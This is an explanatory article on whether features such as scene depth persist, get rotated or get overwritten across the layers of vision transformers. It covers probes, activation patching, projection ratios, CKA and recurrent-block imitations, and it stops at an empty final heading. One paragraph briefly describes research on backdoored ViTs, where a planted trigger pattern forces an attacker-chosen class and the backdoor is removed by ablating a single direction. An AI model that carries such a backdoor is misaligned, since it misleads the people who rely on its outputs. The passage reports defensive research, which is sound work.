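# Do features persist across the layers of a vision transformer, or do later blocks overwrite them?

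## How a vision transformer passes information from layer to layer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It holds a list of numbers for each patch, revises every list many times in a fixed series of steps, and then classifies the image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Until then, computer vision had been dominated by convolutional networks, which have the importance of neighbouring pixels built into every layer.

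Partway through the network, the numbers representing a patch often contain more than hints about the object's class. Researchers can use them to estimate whether an edge crosses the patch or how far the surface it shows is from the camera. It is less clear what happens to this information afterwards. The architecture allows later layers to leave it unchanged, compute it again or overwrite it.

### From one image to 197 running vectors

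The model ViT-B/16 (B for the base size, 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) divides a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce the patch's embedding, which also has 768 numbers. (The two counts match by coincidence; ViT-L/16, the next size up, turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.) The model then adds a learned position vector to each embedding, because the embedding alone doesn't encode where in the grid the patch came from.

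The model adds a class token to the sequence of 196 patches. This token corresponds to no patch, and its vector starts with the same learned values for every image. The classifier at the end of the network uses only this token's vector as input. Here, a token is a position in the sequence, either a patch or the class token, with its own vector of 768 numbers. A token's state is the value of its vector at a given point in the network.

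The 197 states pass through 12 blocks in sequence. Layer 0 means the states before the first block, layer 1 the states after block 1, and so on to layer 12, so researchers can read the states at 13 points. Each state is a vector of 768 numbers at every layer, so researchers can compare a token's state at layer 3 with its state at layer 9, number by number.

### What a block adds

A block has two parts, an attention sublayer and then an MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer). For a token with state x, the block computes

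a = Attention(LN(x), LN of all the other tokens' states)

x′ = x + a

m = MLP(LN(x′))

new state = x′ + m = x + a + m

LN stands for LayerNorm, a rescaling step covered under the next heading. The plus sign is important because the model adds each sublayer's output, a vector of 768 numbers, to the existing state rather than replacing it. The path that carries x unchanged to the sum is called a skip connection, and every block has two, one around each sublayer.

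*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. A sublayer "reads" from the stream when it takes the state as input and "writes" to it when the model adds the sublayer's output. The paper studied language models, but ViTs have the same additive structure, and later studies of ViTs have adopted the terms.

Of the two sublayers, only attention moves information between tokens. It has 12 heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from each token's normalised state: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the 197 tokens, divides these scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of all 197 values. A learned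 matrix then maps the joined outputs of the 12 heads to the vector a, which has 768 numbers.

The MLP processes each token independently of the others, with the same weights for every token. It expands the token's state from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each number and maps the result back to 768.

A patch token can therefore get information about the rest of the image only through attention. This can happen early, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attend to most of the image. How much a model needs this exchange depends on the task. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a small ViT without its attention sublayers, so that each patch went through the network in isolation and the model pooled the results at the end. It still classified 69.2% of images correctly on a benchmark of 100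 classes, against 78.2% for the ordinary version. Local evidence is evidently enough to classify many images. Scene depth, the distance from the camera to the surface in a patch, seems harder to estimate this way, since a square of plain wall looks much the same at two metres as at five.

### What LayerNorm rescales and what it leaves alone

LayerNorm standardises a state before either sublayer reads it. *Layer Normalization* (2016) defines the operation as subtracting the mean of the state's numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. LayerNorm then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. For example, with four numbers instead of 768, the state (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2.24, so it becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) before the scale and shift. The state (2, 6, 10, 14), which is twice as large, becomes the same four numbers. A sublayer's input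 therefore depends on the pattern of a state's numbers but not on their overall size.

The skip connection bypasses both the normalisation and the sublayer. While the sublayer works on (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), the stream still holds (1, 3, 5, 7), and the sublayer's output is added to those original numbers. This arrangement is called Pre-LN. The first transformers, built for language, normalised after the addition (Post-LN), which rescaled the carried vector along with each sublayer's output. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the arrangements in language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and noted that under Pre-LN any large value from an attention or MLP sublayer persists along the skip path. ViT-B/16 is also a Pre-LN model, so the same algebra applies to it.

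Before each sublayer, LayerNorm divides the state of the residual stream by its standard deviation. If later writes double that standard deviation, a vector written earlier reaches the sublayer at half its former strength, even though the vector is unchanged in the stream.

### Why a written vector stays, and why it may not

Putting the 12 updates end to end gives the state of a token at any layer as a plain sum. At layer 8, for instance,

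x₈ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₈ + m₈)

Suppose the MLP of block 3 writes a vector v. Then v is one of the terms in x₃, and the skip connections carry it forward to x₈ and x₁₂ with its length and direction unchanged. A later sublayer can remove v only by writing something that cancels it. If block 6 writes −0.75v, a quarter of v remains from layer 6 onwards. If it writes −v, the state at layer 6 looks as though block 3 had never written v. Elhage and colleagues write, "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it."

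An earlier block's vector v persists unless a later block cancels it. Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make the final class prediction correct, and the objective has no term that rewards a block for leaving an earlier vector in place. A later block can therefore cancel v if doing so helps the prediction or at least does not harm it.

Patch tokens are least constrained at the last layer. The classifier uses only the class token from layer 12. Block 12's attention sublayer still uses the patch tokens from layer 11, but no later calculation uses the patch tokens from layer 12, so training on the class label does not directly constrain what they contain.

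Limited space is also a reason to expect later blocks to erase some of what earlier ones wrote. By the middle of ViT-B/16, six MLP sublayers with 3,072 hidden units each, 18,432 units in total, have written to the same 768 dimensions of the stream. Elhage and colleagues made this argument for language models and reported hints of units that erase what others have written. How far ViTs do the same has to be measured, because the equations don't settle it.

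### Features, directions, probes and patches

To find out whether a piece of information lasts, researchers have to specify it and say how they would recognise it in later layers. A toy example with three numbers per token instead of 768 is enough to explain the four main terms.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge, a colour or scene depth. If the patch at a given grid position shows a chair 3 metres away in photograph A and a wall 6 metres away in photograph B, the feature "scene depth" for that patch has the value 3 in A and 6 in B.

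A direction is a vector of length 1 in the residual stream along which blocks can write or read a feature's value. Suppose the direction for scene depth is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the patch's state is (5, 2.5, 2) in photograph A and (9, 7, 1) in photograph B. The reading along d is found by multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in d and adding the products. This gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 for A and 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 11 for B, where the surface is further away.

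*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole state of a ViT as a combination of many such directions, possibly more of them than the stream has dimensions. This is an assumption, though the paper has some evidence for it in one special case, ViTs with a backdoor, which is a planted pattern that makes the model answer with a class the attacker chose. Removing a single direction from the model's weights cut the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% on average over 33 models, and barely changed accuracy on clean images. If directions outnumber dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere. In the toy case, a later block that writes 10 units along (1, 0, 0), for a purpose unrelated to distance, raises the reading along d by 6.

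Researchers usually find a direction by training a linear probe, which is a linear model that predicts a property from frozen states, using examples where they know the property's true value. With weights w = (0.3, 0.4, 0) and a constant of 0.5, a probe on the toy states predicts 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 metres for photograph A. The same calculation gives 6 metres for photograph B. Dividing w by its length, 0.5, gives the direction d. For a real ViT-B/16 token, the probe has 768 weights and one constant.

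*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method and compared probes to thermometers, because they measure each layer without influencing the model. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the error of probes for the image's class fell almost without interruption, from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. The error can fall even though the network cannot add information about the image, because the layers rearrange the existing information so that a linear model can use it. In a ViT, a single token can also gain information, because attention brings it in from other patches. Either process could explain why a probe fails at layer 2 but succeeds at layer 8. A probe's success also does not prove that any later block uses the property it predicts.

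Activation patching changes a model's internal state instead of only measuring it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which researchers choose two inputs that differ in the respect of interest. They run the model on one and save its internal states, then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen state with the saved one, and see what changes. The result concerns only what differs between the two inputs, because anything they share stays constant. This makes the method more selective than ablation, which sets a state to zero and disturbs everything that depended on it.

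Patching can replace a whole state or only its component along one direction. To replace only the component along d, the toy calculation takes the state from photograph A, (5, 2.5, 2), removes its 5 units along d and adds the 11 units from photograph B, which gives (8.6, 7.3, 2). The probe now predicts 6 metres, though the state still represents the chair in every other respect.

The model then runs on from the patched state. If the later blocks wrote exactly what they would have written without the patch, the 6 extra units along d would reach every later layer intact. But the later blocks read the altered state and may cancel the change, amplify it or pass it to other tokens. Researchers summarise the outcome as a patch effect, the share of the difference between the two inputs that the patch reproduces, measured at a later point in the model. If a probe at layer 8 predicts 3 metres for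 photograph A, 6 for photograph B and 4.5 for A with the patch, the patch effect is (4.5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.5.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, patched scene-depth directions in ViT-B/16 this way and concluded that later blocks easily overwrite the directions found in early layers, while those in middle layers are stable. That claim needs testing, because the effect of a patch depends on the direction, how the later blocks respond, and what the later probe measures.

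## What it can mean for a feature to persist

Suppose block 1 of a ViT writes the scene depth of a patch into that patch's token, and a researcher looks for it again several blocks later. Whether the feature has persisted depends on which of five things the researcher checks:

- Information persists if a newly trained probe can still decode the property from the later state.
- The code persists if the old probe still works on the later state with its weights unchanged.
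- The written vector persists if block 1's own contribution is still in the residual stream, with nothing cancelling it.
- A causal effect persists if changing the early state changes a later reading.
- Geometry persists if the states of different images keep their distances and angles to one another, allowing for a rotation of the whole space.

A network can keep some of these and lose others. Toy networks with two numbers per token and no LayerNorm can show how.

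### Information and code

In the first toy network, block 1 writes scene depth along the first coordinate. A patch 3 metres away has the state (3, 0) at layer 1, and a patch 6 metres away has (6, 0). A probe trained there has the direction (1, 0) and outputs 3 and 6. Each later block rotates the state by 40 degrees by adding the difference between the rotated state and the old one. The 3-metre patch moves to (2.30, 1.93) at layer 2 and to (0.52, 2.95) at layer 3.

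The old probe reads 2.30 metres at layer 2 and 0.52 metres at layer 3. As fractions of the original signal, these are cos 40° = 0.77 and cos 80° = 0.17. A third 40° turn would make the fraction −0.5, and the probe would then rank distant surfaces as nearer than close ones. A new probe trained at layer 3 has the direction (0.17, 0.98) and reads exactly 3 metres, so all the distance information is still there, but little of the signal lies along the old probe's direction.

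The old probe can also pick up another feature. If the second coordinate held the patch's brightness at layer 1, the old probe would output 0.17 times the scene depth minus 0.98 times the brightness at layer 3.

Weather-forecasting networks show a similar gap between reusing the final layer's decoder and adapting it to each layer. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, studied three such networks, two of them built from a variant of the ViT's blocks. They took the decoder that turns the final state into a forecast and applied it to earlier states, first directly and then after a linear map with a constant term, trained separately for each layer. The map lowered the error substantially at every layer, and they concluded that most of the drift between layers was a change of basis, meaning that the same features lay along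 different directions. However, they had trained the maps to imitate the final state, so the mapped states were bound to resemble it somewhat.

A map trained to read one layer can be tested on another. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a map for each layer of several language models to read out the model's prediction of the next word. Their "transfer penalty" is the rise in error when one layer's map is applied to another layer's states. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the penalties were low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, however, that trained maps may show the model's likely final prediction and hide the intermediate steps of its computation.

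In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) directly tested whether the code stays the same across layers in an eight-block transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. At each layer, they trained 243 probes, each to detect whether a particular row, column or box already contained a particular digit. They then ran the probes from each layer on all the other layers without retraining. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly across layers 4 to 7. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the early failures to mean that the board representation is absent before layer 4. Failed transfer alone would show only that the code is different. Determining whether a layer contains the information requires a probe trained on that layer.

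An old probe may also fail only because its threshold no longer fits. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes to later moves in the same puzzles, the share of fully correct answers fell towards zero, yet the probes still ranked every "yes" case above every "no" case. The directions still suited the states, but the fixed threshold no longer did as the board filled up. The same can happen to a scene-depth probe if a later block shifts every state by the same amount. A fair test of the code therefore includes two results, one with the probe unchanged and one with only its constant refitted.

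A network can lose the code for a feature without any change in its output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, in which the hidden states can drift while the output for every input stays the same. A linear decoder trained on the original states soon fails as the states drift.

The turn of 40 degrees per block is only an illustration, and researchers disagree about how far the states of real transformers rotate. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that rotating the whole residual stream of many modern transformers leaves what they compute unchanged, but only if the rotation is the same at every layer. A rotation between two layers is therefore more than a change of coordinates, and a block has to produce it by writing to the residual stream.

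Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) argue in *Tracing Representation Progression* that skip connections allow little such rotation. In a small ViT, the cosine similarity between a token's states at two layers followed the same trend as CKA, a similarity index that ignores rotation. Matching trends don't rule out some rotation, though, and the states of distant layers were almost at right angles.

Directions for single features may turn more than whole states do. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) estimated directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of the range where it formed was 0.285, or about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have given a cosine of 0.970. But Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, and a direction estimated this way also shifts when a block adds new evidence about the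 concept along another axis, even if the old part of the state has not moved.

Fresh probes can also mislead, because even if they succeed at layers 3 and 8, the token may have lost the information in between and received it again through attention. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports a case of information arriving late. In a ViT that classifies images from the average of its tokens, probes on the first patch token predicted the image's class very poorly in the early layers, but by the last layer they did almost as well as probes on the averaged tokens.

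### The written vector

A probe for scene depth cannot settle whether block 1's own contribution is still in the stream, because another block may have written what the probe reads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, track a contribution with the projection ratio

PR(x, v) = (x · v) / (v · v)

where v is the vector that a block, sublayer or head wrote and x is a later state of the same token. The ratio is 1 just after the write if the earlier state had no component along v, and it falls to 0 if later writes cancel v completely. In the rotating network v is (3, 0) and the state at layer 3 is (0.52, 2.95), so the ratio is 1.56 / 9 = 0.17. The two later blocks have cancelled 83% of what block 1 wrote, although a fresh probe loses nothing.

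Janiak and colleagues found a case of cancelling in a language model with four blocks. The output of one attention head in the first block stayed in the stream at a ratio of about 1 until the attention sublayer of the third block, where the ratio dropped to 0.12. When they removed that output from the values that the third block's erasing heads read, but left it in the stream, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So those heads were reading the earlier vector and writing its negative, which is how Janiak and colleagues define erasure.

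The projection ratio can mislead when a block deletes a feature and writes it back. In the second toy network, token A has the state (3, 0) at layer 1, and token B holds a copy of the value 3. Block 2 then updates A in three steps:

1. One attention head attends to A itself and writes (−3, 0), which deletes the feature.
2. Another head in the same sublayer attends to B and writes (0, 3). After the attention sublayer, A's state is (0, 3).
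3. The MLP writes (3, −3), which moves the value back to its old coordinate. A leaves the block with the state (3, 0).

A's state at layer 2 is identical to its state at layer 1. Old and new probes both read 3 metres, so the information and the code persist, but the vector from block 1 does not, because the 3 in A's state now comes from B. A researcher who computes the projection ratio only between blocks gets 1 both times and misses the replacement, because the ratio is 0 only halfway through block 2. If the second head wrote (3, 0) directly, even this dip would disappear, because the deletion and the rewriting would happen in one sublayer. The researcher would then have to measure each head's output separately.

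### Causal effect

Activation patching tests for a causal effect. Suppose a researcher replaces the 3 at layer 1 of the rotating network with the 6 from the more distant patch. The state becomes (6, 0), the two turns take it to (1.04, 5.91), and the fresh probe at layer 3 reads 6 metres. The patch effect is (6 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1. The old probe also gives a patch effect of 1. It reads 0.52 for the near patch and 1.04 for both the distant patch and the patched state, so dividing by the difference between its readings for the two inputs hides how weak its signal has become.

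The same patch has an effect of 0 in the second network. With A at (6, 0) and B still holding 3, the first head writes (−6, 0) and the second writes (0, 3). The MLP then returns A to (3, 0), so the probe at layer 2 reads 3 metres.

These results complicate Sanghavi's interpretation of patch effects. He treats a patch effect near 1 as the result expected from passive carrying, in which a written vector reaches the later layer through the skip connections alone. He reads a decaying effect as evidence that later blocks derive scene depth again from the rest of the state. But the rotating network has a patch effect of 1 even though only 17% of the written vector is left. The patch effect can also fall while the vector stays whole, if later blocks add a second copy of the value elsewhere in the state and the later probe averages the two.

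A researcher can also test whether the change affects the task by checking the model's final output instead of a later probe. Kniazev and Fijalkow did this with 300 Sudoku boards. They replaced the components along three probe directions so that the state represented a digit as already present in the row, column and box of the cell the model was about to fill. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The later blocks evidently use those directions, or something that depends on them, but this result does not show whether the old probes would still read the altered value at each layer between the change and the output.

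### Geometry

Geometry describes how the states for different inputs are arranged relative to each other. For example, three photographs might have the states P = (3, 0), Q = (6, 0) and R = (3, 4) for the same token, where the first coordinate is scene depth and the second is brightness. P is 3 units from Q and 4 from R. Rotating all three states by 40 degrees about the origin changes every coordinate but leaves the distances between them the same.

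If a block instead cancels three quarters of the brightness, R becomes (3, 1) and replaces Q as P's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1. No rotation can undo this, because rotations preserve distances. Scene depth is still fully preserved by the other four tests. The old probe still reads 3, 6 and 3, the written vector is unchanged, and a patch along the first coordinate has its full effect.

Researchers test geometry on real states with orthogonal Procrustes. They put the states of many inputs at two layers into matrices H₁ and H₂, one row per state, and find the rotation or reflection M that minimizes ‖H₁M − H₂‖. Any difference that remains is a change in lengths or angles. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) aligns layers this way before looking for changes that a rotation cannot explain.

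In two language models, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the best rotation with the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. The rotation explained most of what the linear map did. The rest, which the paper calls shear, was three to five times as large in the first layer as in any later one.

However, high scores between neighbouring layers can overstate how much features persist. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) found an almost perfect linear fit from each layer of a language model to the next, but a much worse fit after subtracting the part carried by the skip connections. A score over whole states can also miss a change in a feature that accounts for little of the variation between inputs.

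When a probe stops working, the feature's code may have both rotated and changed its geometry. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) followed probes over further training of the same model rather than across layers. Within 1,500 training steps, the old probes' performance had fallen almost to chance. A linear map plus a constant restored it fully, but the map's rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Geometry also includes the shape of a feature whose values lie along a curve, which no single direction can describe.

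### Which kind "stable" and "overwritten" refer to

The table gives the result of each test for scene depth in the three toy networks. The test in the last row covers the whole state.

| Kind of persistence | Measurement | Two turns of 40° | Deletion and rewriting | Brightness cut by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Newly trained probe at the later layer | All kept | All kept | All kept |
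| Code | Old probe, unchanged | 0.17 of the signal | All kept | All kept |
| Written vector | Projection ratio after every sublayer, with head outputs where needed | 0.17 | 0 halfway through the block; the later 1 comes from the copy | 1 |
| Causal effect | Patch effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometry | Mismatch left after the best rotation | None | None | Distances changed |

"Stable" usually refers to how a feature is encoded. When Kniazev and Fijalkow write that their board representation "remains stable through layer 7", they mean that probes trained on earlier layers keep working. Henry calls a direction stable when it stops turning from one layer to the next, and Beylich and colleagues discuss "representational stability" in terms of a shared basis.

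"Overwritten" usually refers to the vector a block writes, and the most direct evidence of overwriting is a later write that cancels that vector. Sanghavi instead relies on the causal effects of patches. He calls early-layer directions overwritten because the effects of patches there fade quickly, and middle-layer directions "stable geometric features" because the effects last longer.

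## How much token representations change from layer to layer

Most of the evidence that ViTs carry information forward concerns whole states rather than single directions, such as the one for scene depth. For many images, researchers measure how similar the states at one layer are to those at another. A high score means that the blocks in between changed the states little overall, but they may still have erased a particular feature, because one feature can be a very small part of a state.

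### Three measures of change

Token-wise cosine similarity compares the states x and y of one token at two layers:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. Regardless of their lengths, the cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine counts rotation as a change, so one 40-degree turn in the toy network gives a cosine of 0.77.

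Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation, because it compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each layer, subtract the average state over all images from every image's state.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of these centred states. With m images, this gives a table of m × m numbers for each layer, K for one and L for the other.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine between the two:

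CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating all the states at a layer leaves every dot product the same. Doubling their lengths multiplies every dot product by 4, but this factor cancels in CKA's division. The three toy photographs P = (3, 0), Q = (6, 0) and R = (3, 4) therefore have a CKA of 1 with any rotated copy of themselves. If a block cuts the second coordinate, brightness, by three quarters, R becomes (3, 1) and the CKA between the states before and after the block is 0.72.

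The norm ratio compares what a skip connection carries with what the sublayer adds. For a state x and a sublayer output f(x), it is

‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If the state has length 10 and the sublayer writes a vector of length 2, the ratio is 5. An addition of that size can turn the state by at most 11.5 degrees, so the cosine between the states before and after is at least 0.98. The ratio is the same whether the sublayer writes something new or cancels something old, because it does not depend on the direction of the addition.

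### Similar layers and the skip connections between them

In 2021, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* used CKA to compare every pair of layers in several ViTs and ResNets. The ResNets' layers fell into separate stages, with much less similarity between early and late layers. In the ViTs, similarity was high across most of the network, including between lower and higher layers. The paper attributed this to the skip connections.

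Norm ratios in ViT-B/16 supported that explanation, but the class token and the patch tokens changed most at different depths. In the first half of the network, the class token passed mainly through the skip connections, while the sublayers added a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half, the sublayers rewrote much of the class token and changed the patch tokens little. Cosine similarities between each sublayer's input and output showed the same pattern. In ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, most of the late change to the class token came from the MLP sublayers.

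The scene-depth direction is in the patch tokens, so these ratios are relevant to Sanghavi's results. If the second half of the network adds little to the patch tokens, a feature present by the middle layers is exposed to less later change than one written in block 1. That fits his finding that changes to scene depth last longer when he makes them in middle layers. But a small addition can still be concentrated in one direction, and it would barely change the norm ratio.

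The skip connections also keep each patch token tied to its own part of the image. The paper measured how strongly each pixel influences a token. In ViT-B/32, the outputs of the later attention sublayers depended on pixels from the whole image, but the token's own patch dominated again after the skip connection added the token's earlier state back. Even in the final block of the ViTs, an interior patch token had its highest CKA with the pixels at its own position.

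The paper tested the skip connections directly by training several ViTs, each without them in one block. The similarity map showed little similarity between the layers before that block and the layers after it. Training without the connections in a middle block reduced accuracy by 4%.

That small loss matters for the question of persistence. A block without skip connections can pass on only what its sublayers compute afresh, so no earlier vector gets through it passively. Most of the information needed for classification got through anyway. Low similarity between two layers is therefore compatible with preserved information, at least in a network that has learned to work that way. (The paper removed the connections before training, so the experiment does not show what would happen if someone cut them in a finished model.)

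### Small changes between neighbours, large changes overall

CKA is calculated over a whole set of images. Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure that works for a single image, and they chose cosine similarity because they expected skip connections to leave little rotation between layers. They measured the class token of DeiT-S, a small ViT with 384 numbers per token, after subtracting the average state at each layer. For most images, the class token's states at neighbouring layers were highly similar. The similarity fell as the layers got further apart, and states at distant layers were almost at right angles.

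The pattern also depended on the training data. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, the early blocks changed the class token a lot and the later blocks changed it much less. In a model trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the class token kept changing throughout the network.

Jiang and colleagues took the high similarity between neighbouring layers as further evidence against rotation. To support this, they trained a nine-layer network of plain MLPs on handwritten digits. Its CKA scores agreed with its cosine similarities when it had skip connections, but not when it lacked them. Such a mismatch would be expected if the states were rotating.

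This is reasonable evidence against large rotations between adjacent layers, but small rotations could still add up. If each pair of adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, five such steps in the same plane would rotate the state by about 90 degrees.

A gradual replacement of the state can look just as smooth. Jiang and colleagues proved that if a token's state moves in a straight line from its first value to its last, its similarity to the last layer rises at every step. Suppose a state moves this way over 12 blocks, and its first and last values are equally long and at right angles. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers never falls below 0.98, even though each block removes a twelfth of the original state and none of it is left by layer 12.

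### Phases of similar layers

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) asked whether layers with similar states also do similar work in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They compared each token's state at every pair of layers by cosine similarity. Across ViTs with different sizes and training methods, the layers fell into a few contiguous phases. States were similar within a phase and less similar across its boundaries.

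They pointed out that two layers can have similar states and still perform different computations. Their hypothesis was that a trained ViT's blocks can be replaced by a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. The replacement has to reproduce the states at every layer, and not only the final output. To test this, they built an imitation of DINOv2, a ViT that Meta trained without class labels. They called the imitation Raptor and built it in three steps:

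1. They used 10,000 images to measure the similarity between layers, and an algorithm chose the boundaries that made the phases as uniform as possible. For the 12-block version of DINOv2, the best two phases were layers 1–7 and 8–12. The best three were layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.
2. They trained one new block for each phase to predict the next layer's states. At first its inputs included DINOv2's real states. Over the first few passes through the data, the training shifted to the block's own predictions.
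3. They joined the new blocks and trained the whole model to reproduce layers 1 to 12 in sequence, starting from DINOv2's patch embeddings.

A linear probe on the final states of a two-block Raptor classified 81.2% of ImageNet images correctly, which is 96% of DINOv2's 84.5% accuracy. Using three blocks raised accuracy to 83.0%, or 98% of DINOv2's, and adding a fourth improved it by almost nothing.

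Each repeated block varies slightly between uses because it has a small extra network that takes the layer's number as input and rescales the outputs of the two sublayers and of the whole block. Adding this network raised the accuracy of a three-block Raptor by 2.5 percentage points during development. Raptor's states also match DINOv2's only approximately. Their cosine similarity was mostly above 0.7, and at 0.7 a rescaled copy of Raptor's state would still miss 51% of the squared length of DINOv2's.

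In a second experiment, Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's blocks with copies of its other blocks. ImageNet accuracy was preserved when the copies came from the same phase but collapsed when they came from another. This is stronger evidence of shared function than similar states alone. However, blocks in the same phase also tend to be closer together, so distance may explain some of the difference.

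Some of this structure exists before training. Raptor reproduced the states of untrained ViTs even better than those of trained ones, so the additive architecture alone evidently makes neighbouring layers easy to imitate. Training also affects the phases. When Jacobs and colleagues trained small ViTs while randomly skipping blocks, both the similarity between layers and Raptor's fit increased.

### Directions that settle late

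Jacobs and colleagues also tracked the direction of each token's state through the largest version of DINOv2, using 10,000 images. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between the token's state and its state at the last layer, which ignores the steady growth in the states' lengths. The cosine rose slowly, then steeply, and levelled off near 1 in the late layers. It must equal 1 at the last layer, where the state is compared with itself, so the informative result is how early it levels off.

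The register tokens, extra tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no patch, settled first, followed by the patch tokens. The class token changed direction most sharply near the end and settled only in the last phase. This agrees with the norm ratios from 2021, even though the earlier models learned from class labels and DINOv2 did not. Later blocks also partly corrected small random perturbations to the patch tokens.

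In the last phase, the changes to different patch tokens pointed increasingly in the same direction. They also had an effective rank of about six, so most of the change lay along a handful of directions in the residual stream. If the direction for scene depth was one of these, the last blocks could change it heavily even while the state as a whole seemed to have settled; otherwise, they would mostly change it little. If a block added exactly the same vector to every patch token, all the depth readings would shift by the same amount, and the differences between near and far patches would stay the same.

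### One block applied many times

Two studies from 2026 went further than Raptor and used a single block for the whole network. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained such a model from scratch. Their model used 768 numbers per token and applied its block 12 times. It classified 77.9% of ImageNet images correctly with 8.6 million parameters, while an ordinary ViT-B trained the same way reached 78.9% with 86.6 million.

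The result depended on the width of the residual stream. With 384 numbers per token, a single block reached 68.1%, compared with 78.2% for 12 separate blocks. Applying the single block up to 18 times barely helped. Six distinct blocks, each applied twice, reached 78.1%.

The same block can have a different effect each time it is applied. Using CKA, Byra and colleagues found that the class token's state kept changing from step to step and that the changes accumulated. What the attention heads did also changed. The best head for finding the main object was most accurate around the middle steps and then got worse, while classification kept improving.

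They also tested whether the same weights matter at every step. They split the matrix that produces the attention values into separate directions and removed 60% of them. The model classified about 54% of images correctly when they chose the remaining directions separately for each step, but only about 23% when they kept the same directions at every step.

The toy network that rotates every state by 40 degrees is also recurrent, since it applies the same operation at every layer. Yet a probe trained on layer 1 soon fails on later layers. So even if one repeated block could imitate a ViT perfectly, that would not show whether the ViT encodes scene depth the same way in every layer.

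In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) used one attention sublayer for the whole network but let the MLP vary across layers. Their model, reViT, stores up to eight MLPs and blends their weights in proportions that depend only on the layer. They trained it to match only DINOv2's final states. They also remeasured scene depth in the original Raptor models with their own linear probes. The scene-depth errors in the table are in metres, on a standard set of indoor photographs. The segmentation score, out of 100, measures how well a linear probe labels the objects and surfaces in an image.

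| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Scene-depth error (Jacobs and colleagues) | Scene-depth error (Bulat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 12 blocks | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 | 0.567 |
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 | 0.605 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 | 0.567 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| reViT, 1 MLP | 79.4% | 39.7 | – | 0.583 |
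| reViT, 8 MLPs | 83.9% | 45.8 | – | 0.554 |

The imitations match DINOv2 less closely than their classification accuracy suggests. The three-block Raptor lost 2% of DINOv2's accuracy but 9% of its segmentation score. Jacobs and colleagues also measured a 7% higher scene-depth error than DINOv2's. Bulat and colleagues found no increase in depth error, so the increase seems to depend on how the probe is built and trained. They did not repeat the segmentation measurements for Raptor.

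With eight MLPs, reViT had a slightly lower scene-depth error than DINOv2, although reViT's training did not constrain the intermediate layers. Scene depth can therefore be about equally easy to predict from two networks' final representations even if the information passed through their layers differently.

### What a high similarity can hide

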